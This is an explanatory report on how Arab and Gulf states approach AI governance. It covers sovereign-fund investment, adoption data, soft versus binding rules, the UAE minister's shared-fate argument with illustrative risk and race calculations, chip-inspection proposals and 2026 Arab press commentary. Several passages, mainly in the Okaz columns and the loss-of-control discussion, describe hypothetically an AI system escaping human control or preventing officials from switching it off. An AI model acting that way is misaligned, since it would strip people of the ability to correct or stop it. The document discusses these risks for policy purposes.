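# How Arab and Gulf states approach the governance of artificial intelligence

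## The region, its AI ambitions and the terms of the debate

AI governance consists of the laws, policies, standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of the literature on it deals with the United States and China, whose companies train almost all frontier models (general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached), or with the European Union, whose AI Act of 2024 is the best-known law on the subject. Some Arab governments spend on AI at a rate few other states can match, and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) has brought it into public administration unusually fast. But when an Arab ministry worries about a frontier model, the model is usually one that its country has bought or partly owns, and could not build for itself.

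The League of Arab States has 22 members, from Mauritania to Oman. At the United Nations they coordinate as the Arab Group and sometimes take a common position. Six of them (Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman) form the Gulf Cooperation Council, or GCC, a bloc of monarchies that grew rich on oil and gas. Pericàs Riera (2026) points out in *EU–Arab Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence*, a College of Europe policy brief, that the region has no harmonised framework for AI, although an Arab working group has existed since 2019 to draw up a joint strategy.

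### Investors and users

Money divides the region more sharply than anything else. The Gulf monarchies now invest in AI around the world through sovereign wealth funds, which are state investment funds built up largely from oil and gas income. Khaleej Times' *UAE’s Mubadala leads as Mena SWFs spend Dh374 billion despite US-Iran war* (2026) cites figures from the consultancy Global SWF showing that state investors in the Middle East and North Africa put $102 billion into 245 deals in the first nine months of 2026. Almost 30 per cent of that value went into technology, including AI. Abu Dhabi's Mubadala invested the most, $26.2 billion, including its subsidiaries' contributions to funding rounds for OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American AI developers.

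The figure is only a rough guide to AI spending because "technology" is a loose category. The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026) gives a narrower figure for 2025, when state-owned investors worldwide put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation. Mubadala supplied $12.9 billion of that and the Kuwait Investment Authority $6 billion.

Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and most other Arab states have no capital on this scale. They mostly use AI that others make and build skills through partnerships. Pericàs Riera cites Egypt's 2024 agreement with Italy on a joint centre to develop applications and train workers, and Morocco's memorandum with the French developer Mistral AI on training and applied research.

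Everyday use follows a different pattern. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates that 70.1 per cent of people aged 15 to 64 in the UAE used a generative AI product in the first quarter of 2026, the highest share in the world. The world average was 17.8 per cent. Qatar's share was 41.8 per cent, and below it the ranking mixes Gulf states with their neighbours. Jordan's share (29.7 per cent) was about the same as Saudi Arabia's (29.4), and Lebanon's (27.3) was higher than Oman's (26.5) and Kuwait's (21.1). Egypt (14.8) and Morocco (11.7) were below the world average. For the second quarter, the Thai news site RYT9 (2026), reporting on Microsoft's next edition, gives 73.3 per cent for the UAE and 18.8 per cent for the world.

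Microsoft derives these figures from usage data on its own platforms, then adjusts for device share, internet access and population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that some countries with too little data receive a regional average instead. That is presumably why Sudan and Somalia have exactly the same figures as Ethiopia and Tanzania in every period. Bahrain is not included. Microsoft also has an interest in the results as a supplier, since 35,000 government employees in Abu Dhabi have access to its Copilot assistant, according to The National's *UAE pulls ahead in global ranking on AI adoption* (2026). The UAE's lead is wide enough to hold despite these problems, but the gap between Jordan and Saudi Arabia is too small to be reliable.

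### Why Gulf governments want AI

The Gulf states' oldest reason for pursuing AI is to earn income beyond oil. Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens (2025), in *AI Governance in the GCC States*, found that economic diversification was a common theme in the bloc's national AI strategies. The 2026 war between the United States and Iran made diversification more urgent but harder to fund. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off Gulf exporters' main sea route, and Khaleej Times reported budget deficits of $23.1 billion in Kuwait and $5.8 billion in Qatar, which could push both governments to draw on their sovereign wealth funds. Gulf funds have kept investing so far, and Martin (2026), in *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*, cites a forecast of $136 billion for the full year, which would be the second-highest total on record.

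Energy is the region's clearest advantage. Training and running AI takes compute, meaning chips and the data centres that house them, and data centres use enormous amounts of electricity. Pericàs Riera says that abundant land and fairly low energy costs help Saudi Arabia attract data centres. Andrew Hanna, who runs the regional technology company ZainTech, made the same point to Ghanem in *‘No longer a future concept’* and added that sovereign funds drive much of the growth. Hanna sells digital services in the Gulf and has reason to be optimistic, but his claims about cheap power and available capital are well founded.

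Gulf rulers can also set national targets without a long fight in parliament. According to Mondaq's *The UAE Artificial Intelligence And Data Authority*, the UAE Cabinet announced in April 2026 that half of federal government sectors, services and operations would move within two years to agentic AI, systems that carry out a task over several steps with little human direction. The first agents followed in May, for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and technical support, according to The National's *UAE unveils AI and data authority to create 'faster and smarter' government* (2026).

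Population size is also a factor in the Gulf's AI ambitions. Citizens are a minority of residents in the UAE, Qatar and Kuwait, and these economies depend on foreign labour. Automation could allow them to grow without a matching rise in the number of migrants. A small population also means few specialists, and Albous and colleagues found that Gulf states consistently acknowledge a shortage of AI talent in their strategies. The UAE plans to train 80,000 federal workers, from ministers to junior staff, to use AI agents.

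### The main bodies

A few names recur in almost every discussion of AI policy in the region.

- Omar Al Olama has been the UAE's minister of state for artificial intelligence since October 2017, when no other country had such a post. Since June 2026 he has also chaired a new Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority, which combines the functions of three earlier federal bodies.
- The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) leads AI policy for the Saudi government and hosts the Global AI Summit in Riyadh.
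- G42 is an Abu Dhabi company that develops AI and runs data centres.
- The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, makes the Falcon family of models, including one for Arabic and its dialects.
- Humain is the national AI company that Saudi Arabia launched in 2025. The kingdom's Public Investment Fund owns it.
- Hamad Bin Khalifa University in Doha, part of the state-backed Qatar Foundation, does research on AI and on Islamic ethics.

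State and industry are hard to separate in the region. Albous and colleagues list G42 under the private sector, but its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is a brother of the UAE's president. A Gulf developer's promises and a Gulf ministry's policies may therefore come from people who answer to the same family. This can make the promises easier to carry out, but it also makes it harder for a regulator to punish a company that breaks them.

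### The risks under discussion

Speakers at Gulf conferences often put very different dangers under the single word "risk", and the remedies differ too.

Misuse is intentional harm, such as fraud, a cyberattack or a disinformation campaign. Kuwait's communications minister, Omar Al Omar, was referring to this kind of harm when he told an intergovernmental meeting in February 2026 that misinformation endangers social cohesion, Ghanem reported. Critics outside the region say governments may also misuse AI. Pericàs Riera describes the Dubai police's Oyoon project, which uses real-time facial recognition, and a Riyadh system of more than 1,600 cameras in parks that alerts supervisors to "unauthorized gatherings". City authorities present such systems as public safety measures, but the EU's AI Act largely forbids the police to use real-time facial recognition in public places. Better engineering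 will not settle the disagreement between the authorities and their critics, because it is about who needs protection from whom.

An accident is harm that nobody intends, such as an AI tax agent flagging honest companies for fraud. The faster a government hands decisions to such agents, the more it has to care about error rates and appeals.

Loss of control is a more extreme risk, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. The fear is that a system could be capable enough to prevent officials from switching it off, as they can with a faulty tax agent. This concern is mainly about frontier models, so most Arab governments have little direct influence over whether it happens. They can bargain with the developers and the states that host them, or seek common international rules.

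Many citizens in the Gulf work for the state, which is one of the ways rulers share out oil income, so automating half of government would affect that political bargain as well as jobs. The UAE has so far responded with training. Foreigners hold most private-sector jobs, and many of them come from Egypt, Jordan and other poorer Arab states and send wages home. Automation in Dubai or Riyadh could therefore cost households in Cairo or Amman their income.

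Concerns about cultural bias cover models that handle Arabic badly or apply foreign assumptions to questions of religion, family and custom. Albous and colleagues quote a Qatari requirement that the country's AI framework fit its "social, cultural, and religious norms", and they treat the UAE's Arabic-English model Jais as a response to the same worry. Part of the problem is shrinking on its own, as Microsoft reports marked gains on a benchmark that uses the same knowledge questions in 14 languages, including Arabic. But a model that does well on such a test in Arabic can still give advice that a family in Doha would find alien, which the test cannot detect.

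Dependence on foreign suppliers raises the worry that someone abroad could cut off, degrade or inspect a system the country relies on. Pericàs Riera warns that gaps in skills and research could lock parts of the region into reliance on a few outside providers. Governments have responded with plans for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can run, test and change without another country's permission. Few can achieve this fully. G42 and Humain needed American authorisation for their Nvidia chips in November 2025. Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026) found that almost half of the $53.9 billion Gulf funds invested in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, including funding rounds for Anthropic and xAI. These investments may earn goodwill in Washington, but owning a share in an AI company does not remove the need for American authorisation.

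The remedies can also conflict. A government that escapes dependence by building stronger models at home takes on more of the responsibility for misuse and loss of control.

### Kinds of rule

Soft regulation steers AI through strategies, principles and guidance that carry no legal penalty. SDAIA's AI Ethics Principles, for example, sort AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does, but do not impose fines on companies that ignore them. Albous and colleagues, who compared the strategies of all six GCC states, consider soft regulation the bloc's usual approach.

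Opinions differ on whether light rules work. Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) praises the UAE for guidelines that gave clear direction without "compliance paralysis", and cites a survey in which about 67 per cent of people there trusted AI, against 32 per cent in the United States. But trust and uptake are poor evidence of safety, and Microsoft sells AI, so it gains from light rules. Albous and colleagues warn of ethicswashing, or publishing ethical principles to look responsible without changing conduct.

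Binding law carries penalties or other legal consequences. One example is the UAE's Federal Decree-Law No. 45 of 2021, which protects personal data whether a company feeds customers' records into an AI system or keeps them in a spreadsheet. The UAE has no general AI statute, and Mondaq stresses that the creation of the new Authority did not introduce one.

Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI, such as diagnosing patients or granting loans, rather than the models themselves. Guidance from the UAE's health regulators on adopting AI is one example. A use-based rule can be "soft" or binding, because those terms describe its legal force, not what it covers. Regulation 10 of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own data protection law, is both use-based and binding. Since September 2023 it has governed the processing of personal data by autonomous and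 semi-autonomous systems, whichever model they use. The approach is weak on powerful general models that have no particular use yet, because no sector regulator is responsible for them.

### Official and independent voices

Governments, ruling families and companies close to them own or finance much of the Arab media, which limits how much published commentary reveals about what people in the region think of AI. The Egyptian state owns *Al-Ahram*, Qatar's government funds Al Jazeera, a Saudi group with ties to the royal family owns *Asharq Al-Awsat*, and Sheikh Mansour bin Zayed, a vice president of the UAE, owns *The National* in Abu Dhabi. A columnist at such an outlet may write sincerely about the dangers of American chatbots but has much less room to attack the government's own surveillance cameras.

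News reports can follow the official line very closely. When the UAE created its AI and data authority in June 2026, whole sentences in The National's report matched the government's announcement almost word for word (published by Zawya as *Mohammed bin Rashid approves establishing the Artificial Intelligence and Data Authority*). The announcement left open whether the new body has any power over private companies, and the legal commentary on Mondaq advised readers not to assume that it does.

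An author's employer is only a rough guide to independence. Albous and colleagues work at a college in Kuwait, a university in Bahrain and a school of government in Dubai named after the emirate's ruler, yet they criticise the region's reliance on unenforceable principles and the weak role of civil society. Authors from outside the region have their own aims. Pericàs Riera, who is blunt about surveillance, also urges the European Union to win influence over Arab AI policy before American and Chinese companies settle it.

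## The argument that humanity shares one fate

In May 2023 Omar Al Olama called for a global coalition to regulate the development and use of AI. That same week, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had told a US Senate panel that regulating AI was critical. Speaking at The National's Connectivity Forum, Al Olama said that countries such as the UAE could not wait while company heads and lawmakers worked out a plan. He argued that even if the UAE had the best safeguards on Earth, AI going wrong in China, the United States, Britain or anywhere else would still harm its people "because of our interconnectedness".

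In its simplest form, the shared-fate argument is that harm from AI crosses borders, so no country can make itself safe alone and all have a stake in common oversight. Al Olama made this argument again at the 2024 World Economic Forum meeting in Davos. According to GZERO Media's *Understand AI first, then regulate, urges UAE AI minister*, he listed AI with climate change and pandemics as humanity's big impending challenges and said that countries could not regulate it separately. He also said that officials had to learn about AI before they tried to regulate it together, because some of those involved were approaching it "with ignorance".

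### The steps of the argument

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI that a developer builds or releases in one country can do serious harm in others.
2. Countries share so many networks, markets and suppliers that no government can keep all of that harm out.
3. A government can impose safeguards only on developers within its reach.
4. Therefore a country with perfect safeguards at home is still in danger from developers elsewhere.
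5. Safeguards that covered every developer would reduce the danger, at a cost that each country could accept.
6. Therefore every country has a stake in common oversight.

Al Olama's remarks about interconnectedness support the first four steps. For the fifth, he compared AI to nuclear weapons. He said the world knows when a country starts to enrich uranium to weapons grade, even if the country doesn't disclose it, and that AI needs "the same level of rigour, the same level of oversight". The argument relies heavily on this comparison, because someone can accept that national rules are not enough and still doubt that international ones would do better.

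The early steps of the argument hold best for harm that travels over networks. Emarat Al Youm's newspaper column *كارثة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. هل فات أوان النجاة؟* ("The AI disaster: is it too late to escape?", 2026) begins with an attack on a hospital, in which an intruder uses AI to open a gap in its defences. An employee opens an attachment, the network fails, patients' files vanish from the screens and doctors postpone an operation. The intruder could be in one foreign country and the company that trained the model in another, and the hospital's regulator would have no power over either.

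Other harms are local. If a ministry's AI tax agent wrongly accuses a shopkeeper, or a city points facial recognition cameras at a park, a local rule can stop the harm and foreign cooperation adds very little. A government that talks about AI only as a danger to all humanity overlooks these cases, although it has more power over them than over what AI companies do in California.

Governments also differ in how much power they have beyond their borders. The EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell in the European market, and the US government can decide which countries receive advanced American chips. The UAE has a small market and makes no such chips, so Al Olama's claim about the limits of national rules is close to literally true for most frontier developers.

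### An illustrative calculation

Suppose, for illustration, that ten countries have one AI developer each, and that each developer has an independent 1 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster that crosses borders. The chance that all ten get through the year safely is 0.99 to the tenth power, or about 90.4 per cent. That leaves about a 9.6 per cent chance of at least one disaster.

If one country removes its own developer's risk entirely, the other nine have a 0.99 to the ninth power chance of a safe year, or about 91.4 per cent. The country still faces a danger of 8.6 per cent, so perfect regulation at home has lowered its risk by about one percentage point. A weaker rule that only halved each developer's risk, to 0.5 per cent, but covered all ten would have lowered the total much further, to 4.9 per cent.

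The result depends heavily on where the developers are. If seven of the ten were in a single country, that country could cut the yearly danger from 9.6 to 3.0 per cent on its own. It would still not be safe, since 3.0 per cent a year adds up to about 26 per cent over ten years, but it would have much less reason to wait for others. The shared-fate argument therefore becomes less persuasive as a country's control over the danger grows, and it is least persuasive to the United States and China, whose consent matters most.

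The assumption that developers fail independently is also doubtful, because they use similar methods and could share the same flaw. In the extreme case, where all ten fail together or not at all, the total yearly risk falls to only 1 per cent. But a country that removes its own developer's risk gains nothing in that case, because the other nine still fail together.

### Consent and uncertainty

Al Olama argues from self-interest that the UAE should want common oversight because its people could get hurt. In September 2026, a columnist in the Saudi newspaper Okaz put the idea in moral terms, under a headline about who holds AI's off switch. A researcher had just resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of gambling with human lives. The columnist said this testimony was worth hearing, but that it was a warning about a possible future, not scientific proof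 that disaster was inevitable.

In the columnist's account, a very efficient system with a badly specified goal, wide permissions and no overseer able to stop it would be dangerous even if it did not hate people, because the calculation that governs its behaviour could leave out human safety. As AI does more of the work of building the next AI, people could go from making it to observing it, and then to depending on decisions they cannot review.

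The columnist then asks who gave a small number of companies the right to decide how much risk humanity bears. The columnist argues that shareholders can keep the profits, but the losses to civilisation would extend beyond the companies to people who never agreed to the experiment.

Economists would call this an externality, a cost that falls on people outside the transaction. For example, a company might expect to earn $10 billion from a model that has a 1 per cent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, five times the profit. But the company's owners can lose no more than the company is worth, say $500 billion, so their own expected loss is only $5 billion. The release still looks profitable to them.

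Consent is a hard standard to apply, because a veto for each person on Earth would stop most new technology. Companies build chemical plants without asking every neighbour for permission. The Okaz columnist instead asks for independent oversight, tests that others can verify, accountability for incidents, and agreements against handing fateful decisions to systems whose limits nobody understands. These measures would give outsiders a say without letting any one of them block a release.

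Gulf governments are poorly placed to speak for people who never agreed, because their own funds help finance the developers. A shopkeeper in Jeddah or a labourer in Sharjah had no part in that decision, and can make the moral version of the argument more naturally than their governments can. It applies to Gulf developers as much as to American ones.

A columnist in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan started from how little is known about AI's effects in a November 2026 column. The columnist takes the idea of an "evidence dilemma" from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges more slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts early may entrench measures that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave its people exposed to serious harm. The evidence already available can also be mixed. The columnist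 cites an International Monetary Fund study of more than 700 million job advertisements in 110 economies, which found that demand fell by nearly 10 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, while demand for AI skills grew fast.

The columnist proposes a specialised United Nations institution to help states follow new AI capabilities and risks, exchange scientific knowledge and bring their principles and standards closer together. The columnist says it should not slow innovation or add a layer of international bureaucracy, and that it should help states manage their uncertainty about AI's future but need not claim to know that future.

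The Al Bayan columnist's argument requires less proof than Al Olama's, which depends on the claim that a disaster abroad would reach the UAE. The columnist's relies only on the possibility of a disaster and the fact that most countries cannot investigate it on their own. These weaker premises justify only a limited institution, which could tell governments more about a dangerous model but could not stop anyone from releasing it.

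The UN already has part of what the column proposes. Shorouk News' *الموافقة على لجنة أممية لبحث تأثير الذكاء الاصطناعي رغم اعتراض أمريكا*, an Egyptian article from February 2026, reports that the General Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel to study AI's effects and risks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said the panel would let all member states take part as equals, whatever their technological capacity. But a panel of scientists serving three-year terms is much more limited than a permanent institution that works on standards.

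Haytham Ereifej goes much further in an article for Jordan Daily. He wants a treaty modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and an international agency that would monitor advanced laboratories and assess every new model before its release. He compares this agency to four bodies that do different jobs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons send inspectors into facilities. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reviews published science and does not carry out inspections, and the World Health Organization mainly advises and coordinates. The Al Bayan proposal resembles the climate panel, while Ereifej's agency would need inspectors.

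### Unequal exposure, unequal power

Okaz's *من هم الناجون من خطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*, a second column from September 2026, asks who would survive if a highly capable system escaped control, and argues that no group can count on safety. Even people who never use AI rely on banks and companies that do, and on digital networks for power and transport. The columnist distinguishes direct from indirect exposure, however, and does not treat the danger as the same for everyone. Highly digitised states have better defences but offer attackers more targets. Developing states are less exposed but also less able to withstand a failure.

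The UAE's residents and government rely on AI unusually heavily, so by this reasoning it is among the more exposed countries in the world. A poor Arab state with paper records would lose less on the first day of an AI failure, but it might take far longer to recover if the failure cut off its food imports or the wages its citizens earn in the Gulf.

The columnist also sees a weakness in the claim that no country can make itself safe alone, because a government can limit the damage from a disaster it cannot prevent. The columnist writes that the safest state is the one that can work both with and without AI, because it keeps staff who can run essential systems by hand. Every bank and institution should therefore ask what would happen if its AI systems disappeared for a week or a month.

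In the ten-developer example, suppose a disaster would do 100 units of damage to a country. At a 9.6 per cent yearly chance, the country's expected loss is 9.6 units a year. Removing the risk from its own developer would cut that to 8.6, while backup systems that halve the damage would cut it to 4.8. A country that mostly imports AI may well gain more from preparing at home than from strict rules for its few developers.

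Countries can prepare for a failed network or a bank that loses its systems, but preparation offers little against the worst outcomes, such as a loss of control over AI that no government could reverse. The case for common oversight is strongest for these outcomes. The argument also holds when countries are unequally exposed, because a country does not need to face the same danger as its neighbour to have a stake in avoiding it. But it does not show that all countries should want the same rules or bear the same burden under them.

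Power is spread even less evenly than exposure. The Al Bayan columnist asks whether AI will distribute capability more widely or concentrate it among those who own the compute, data and models. Syria's state news agency, SANA, reports in *الأمم المتحدة تدعو إلى توظيف الذكاء الاصطناعي وحظر الروبوتات القاتلة* that Guterres urged the Security Council in November 2026 to prevent such a concentration in a few states and companies. A common oversight body could worsen the imbalance if the leading AI states wrote its rules and everyone else only obeyed them. The usual reply is that smaller states already live with decisions made in Washington, Beijing and San Francisco, and would at least have a vote in a common body. The strength of that reply depends on whether the vote could bind the leading states.

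### Why a common danger may not slow a race

A shared danger does not necessarily make anyone careful. The Okaz columnist who wrote about the off switch described a paradox in which each competitor may carry on because it fears the others will, even when all of them know the danger. A simple game with invented numbers shows how this can happen.

Two countries, A and B, each choose to slow down or race. If they make the same choice, neither leads and each gains 6 from AI. If only one races, it takes the lead and gains 10, while the other gains 3. Each country that races also adds a 10 per cent chance of a disaster in which both countries would lose 20, which is an expected loss of 2 for each. Subtracting these losses gives the following results.

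| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| A races | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does. If B slows down, A gets 8 by racing instead of 6, and if B races, A gets 2 instead of 1. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both could have had 6 by slowing down. This happens even though both countries understand the danger, which falls on them equally and is already included in the payoffs. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

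A larger danger changes the outcome. The table sets the expected loss from each racer, *d*, at 2. When B slows down, A gets 10 − *d* by racing and 6 by slowing, so racing is better only if *d* is below 4. When B races, A gets 6 − 2*d* by racing and 3 − *d* by slowing, so racing is better only if *d* is below 3. Once *d* is above 4, each country prefers to slow down whatever the other does. If each racer adds a 10 per cent chance of disaster, each country's loss from a disaster would have to exceed 40, or four times the prize for taking the lead, for *d* to be that high.

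Much of the disagreement over slowing down is about the size of *d*. The Okaz columnist notes that Donald Trump called fears of AI a hoax on 14 September 2026. A leader who believes that will put *d* near zero and race. But if a disaster would end civilisation, even a small chance of one could outweigh the benefit of any lead. The Al Bayan proposal lacks enforcement powers, but it could still be useful, because a trusted body that brought rival governments' estimates of *d* closer together could change what they choose.

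When *d* stays small, countries will hold back only if breaking an agreement has consequences. In the table, a country that breaks a promise to slow down gains 2, so it will keep the promise only if it expects a penalty of more than 2. If inspectors catch half of all violations, the penalty has to be above 4. Retaliation is the other possible deterrent. If the two countries play the game repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, each can deter the other by threatening to race in every round after a violation. The threat fails if either country believes that the first to build a sufficiently powerful system will never need to play again.

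Robin Geiss heads the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, which launched a forum on military AI in October 2026. In *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News, he says that global competition poses serious obstacles but that concern about AI already crosses geopolitical blocs. His example is a proposed AI safety alert system between the United States and China. Such a system could keep an accident from turning into a war, but it would not limit how fast either side develops AI.

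The UAE doesn't fit neatly into either role in this game. A country that sits out the race faces an expected loss of 4 when both others run, and it gets no share of the prize. Al Olama described this position in 2023. But Gulf money is now invested in the racers, so a faster race also brings the region income. Faisal Al Bannai, an adviser to the UAE's president, has said that nobody will slow down.

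### Uranium and software

Al Olama's nuclear comparison matters because penalties depend on detection, and uranium's physical properties make detection easier. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, and weapons-grade uranium about 90 per cent. Enriching uranium to that level at scale takes large numbers of centrifuges, which separate its isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Inspectors can count the centrifuges, measure the enrichment level and wipe surfaces for particles that show what a plant has been doing.

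Even so, international monitoring does not always detect secret enrichment. Iraq ran a secret enrichment programme in the 1980s while it was a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors grasped its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. Nuclear monitoring has made cheating slower, riskier and more expensive, which is a more realistic aim for AI than the certainty Al Olama described.

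Software gives inspectors much less to find. A trained model is a file of numbers that someone can copy in hours and store almost anywhere. Within weeks of Al Olama's speech, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released its Falcon 40B model for anyone to download, and no agency could have recalled the copies afterwards. The same chips can train a weather model or a hacking tool. AI also has no accepted equivalent of 90 per cent enrichment, a measurement that shows a country has moved from civilian to dangerous work. Geiss made a similar point about military AI, saying it was hard to tell when people were actually losing control. According to Sada El-Balad's *الأمم المتحدة لبحوث نزع السلاح يطرح مبادرات لحوكمة الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Egyptian report on the same briefing, he also said that a small group of states and companies was shaping security in ways that existing arms control systems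 were not designed to handle.

Supporters of inspection can answer that the hardware is far easier to monitor than the model file. Training a frontier model takes at least tens of thousands of advanced chips, running for weeks in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Very few companies can make the chips. An international agency could register each chip as it left the factory, visit data centres to check that the registered chips were there, and compare their power use with the operator's declarations. Chips could also keep a tamper-resistant record of their work. Inspectors could then repeat a small, randomly chosen part of a training run and check the results against the record. Before release, they could test the finished model for dangerous abilities, as Ereifej proposes.

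Each of these checks has a gap. The register would not include chips sold before it began. As methods improve, a given ability requires fewer chips, so a limit that catches every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, so a stolen copy could do damage from a site too small to attract an inspector. Companies would also resist letting foreigners near their most valuable secrets. Monitoring chips could plausibly detect the largest training runs, which are the most likely source of a loss of control. It would do much less to stop criminals from using a model already in circulation, which is the danger in Emarat Al Youm's hospital example.

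Inspectors also need permission to enter, and the United States, which has the most to inspect, has refused even milder arrangements. The General Assembly voted 117 to two in favour of its scientific panel, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted for the panel, as did Russia and China. According to Shorouk News, the American delegate objected that the UN had no business dictating AI governance, and said that Washington would not cede authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The United States therefore seems unlikely to welcome inspectors into its data centres, although its proposal for a hotline with China shows that it will discuss narrower arrangements with a rival.

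The Non-Proliferation Treaty gained members partly because states that gave up nuclear weapons kept the right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised in return to work towards disarmament. The UAE went further than the treaty required when it agreed with the United States in 2009 not to enrich uranium on its own soil, and American cooperation helped it build a nuclear power industry. Ereifej has a similar exchange in mind for AI. The agency he proposes would guarantee fair access to the technology and support developing countries.

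The nuclear bargain also left the five powers with their weapons, and Israel never joined, which Arab governments have complained about for decades. A similar AI treaty could preserve the lead of the United States and China, with other countries agreeing not to develop the most advanced models. Jordan or Morocco would give up little, but the UAE and Saudi Arabia, which are spending heavily to develop their own models, would have to accept at home the kind of limit that Al Olama wanted for the whole world.

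## Arab press commentary on the danger from AI in 2026

Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted the Okaz column about AI's off switch, announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years working on pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Within a week, columnists in Arab newspapers were discussing whether to believe him, and by late October some were writing about what schools, hospitals and governments in the region should do.

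### Coxon's warning

Coxon wrote on X that OpenAI and Anthropic were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and helps build its own successors. He said the people developing AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he added that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press but express fear in private. He wanted rival companies to agree on a pace and thought a temporary ban on some advances might be necessary.

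The headline of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) refers to "3 years of working at the lab", but Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but he worried that it might cut corners as the pressure grew. He left two months before he would have received any shares, which makes a financial motive unlikely.

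*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. On 10 September, Emarat Al Youm reported that Hubinger put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. That horizon is longer than Coxon's. Hubinger's reply is good evidence that people inside the companies hold such fears, but weaker evidence that they are right.

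### The writers and their positions

Eyad Abu Shakra, managing editor of Asharq Al-Awsat, defended Coxon in his Arab News column *Democracy is in retreat and its adversaries on the rise* (2026). Arab News published two more columns that month, by the British-Lebanese journalist Mohamed Chebaro and by Arnab Neil Sengupta, a senior editor there. In Okaz, Firas Tarabulsi wrote about the legal side in September, and Hassan Al-Shamrani wrote about human judgement in October. Kamal Abdel-Malek's column in Emarat Al Youm begins with an attack on a hospital.

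Three other pieces came before the resignation. Al Jazeera published *لم تكن السينما تكذب* ("Cinema was not lying"), an essay about AI and autocracy, in July 2026. Nayef Al-Rodhan, a philosopher at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, wrote *Artificial Superintelligence, Sentience, and Singularity* in February 2026. Mohammed Al-Qarni, an academic and business consultant, wrote *AI risks from an Arab world perspective* for Arab News in 2024.

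| Writer | Main fear | Who or what is to blame | Proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Shakra | AI that escapes control, and elections that lose their meaning | Technology magnates allied with the far right | Little beyond public alarm |
| Chebaro | A race that nobody can slow | Rival states, and an industry too big to restrain | International rules, with little hope of getting them |
| Sengupta | Fewer jobs for beginners, weaker learning, misuse | Companies that are not open enough | A say for Gulf investors, and outside scrutiny |
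| Tarabulsi | AI agents whose actions nobody answers for | Laws that arrive after the harm | Rules on liability in advance |
| Al-Shamrani | People giving up their own judgement | Overreliance in schools, offices and homes | Critical thinking, and a right to contest decisions |
| Abdel-Malek | Cyberattacks, fraud and forged recordings | Criminals, and weak safeguards | Safety tests in Arabic, and shared breach alerts |
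| Al Jazeera | Monopoly over AI, and its use in war | Autocrats and billionaires | Binding rules from the UN Security Council |
| Al-Rodhan | Loss of human dignity or survival | Ethics and governance that lag behind the technology | Global norms centred on dignity |
| Al-Qarni | Systems that clash with Arab values | Development outside the region | Local research and ethical guidelines |

### Extinction and nearer dangers

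Abu Shakra does not think Coxon exaggerates. The column opens with a saying of Ali ibn Abi Talib, the fourth caliph, about how quickly a retreating person meets an advancing death. Abu Shakra also compares AI to a genie let out of a bottle, but adds that a genie, unlike AI, needs someone to rub the lamp.

Abu Shakra's main authority is Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. At the end of 2024 Hinton put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent. According to Marco Massad in the Saudi-owned magazine Al Majalla, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that about 10 per cent within ten years was not unreasonable. The newer figure implies a greater danger, since at a constant yearly rate 10 per cent in ten years becomes about 27 per cent in thirty. Hinton does not present his estimate as precise, because people have never built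 anything more intelligent than themselves.

Much of Abu Shakra's column is about Elon Musk, who said in 2018 that AI was far more dangerous than nuclear weapons but attacked Coxon's warning in 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders asked whether Musk's investments in AI had anything to do with the change. The exchange is embarrassing for Musk, but it does not show which of his positions was correct.

Abu Shakra also fears that technology magnates and the far right will use AI to manipulate politics. That danger depends on AI doing what its owner wants, whereas Coxon feared systems that nobody could control. Breaking up the magnates' power would not solve the problem of control, and a perfectly obedient AI could make political manipulation worse.

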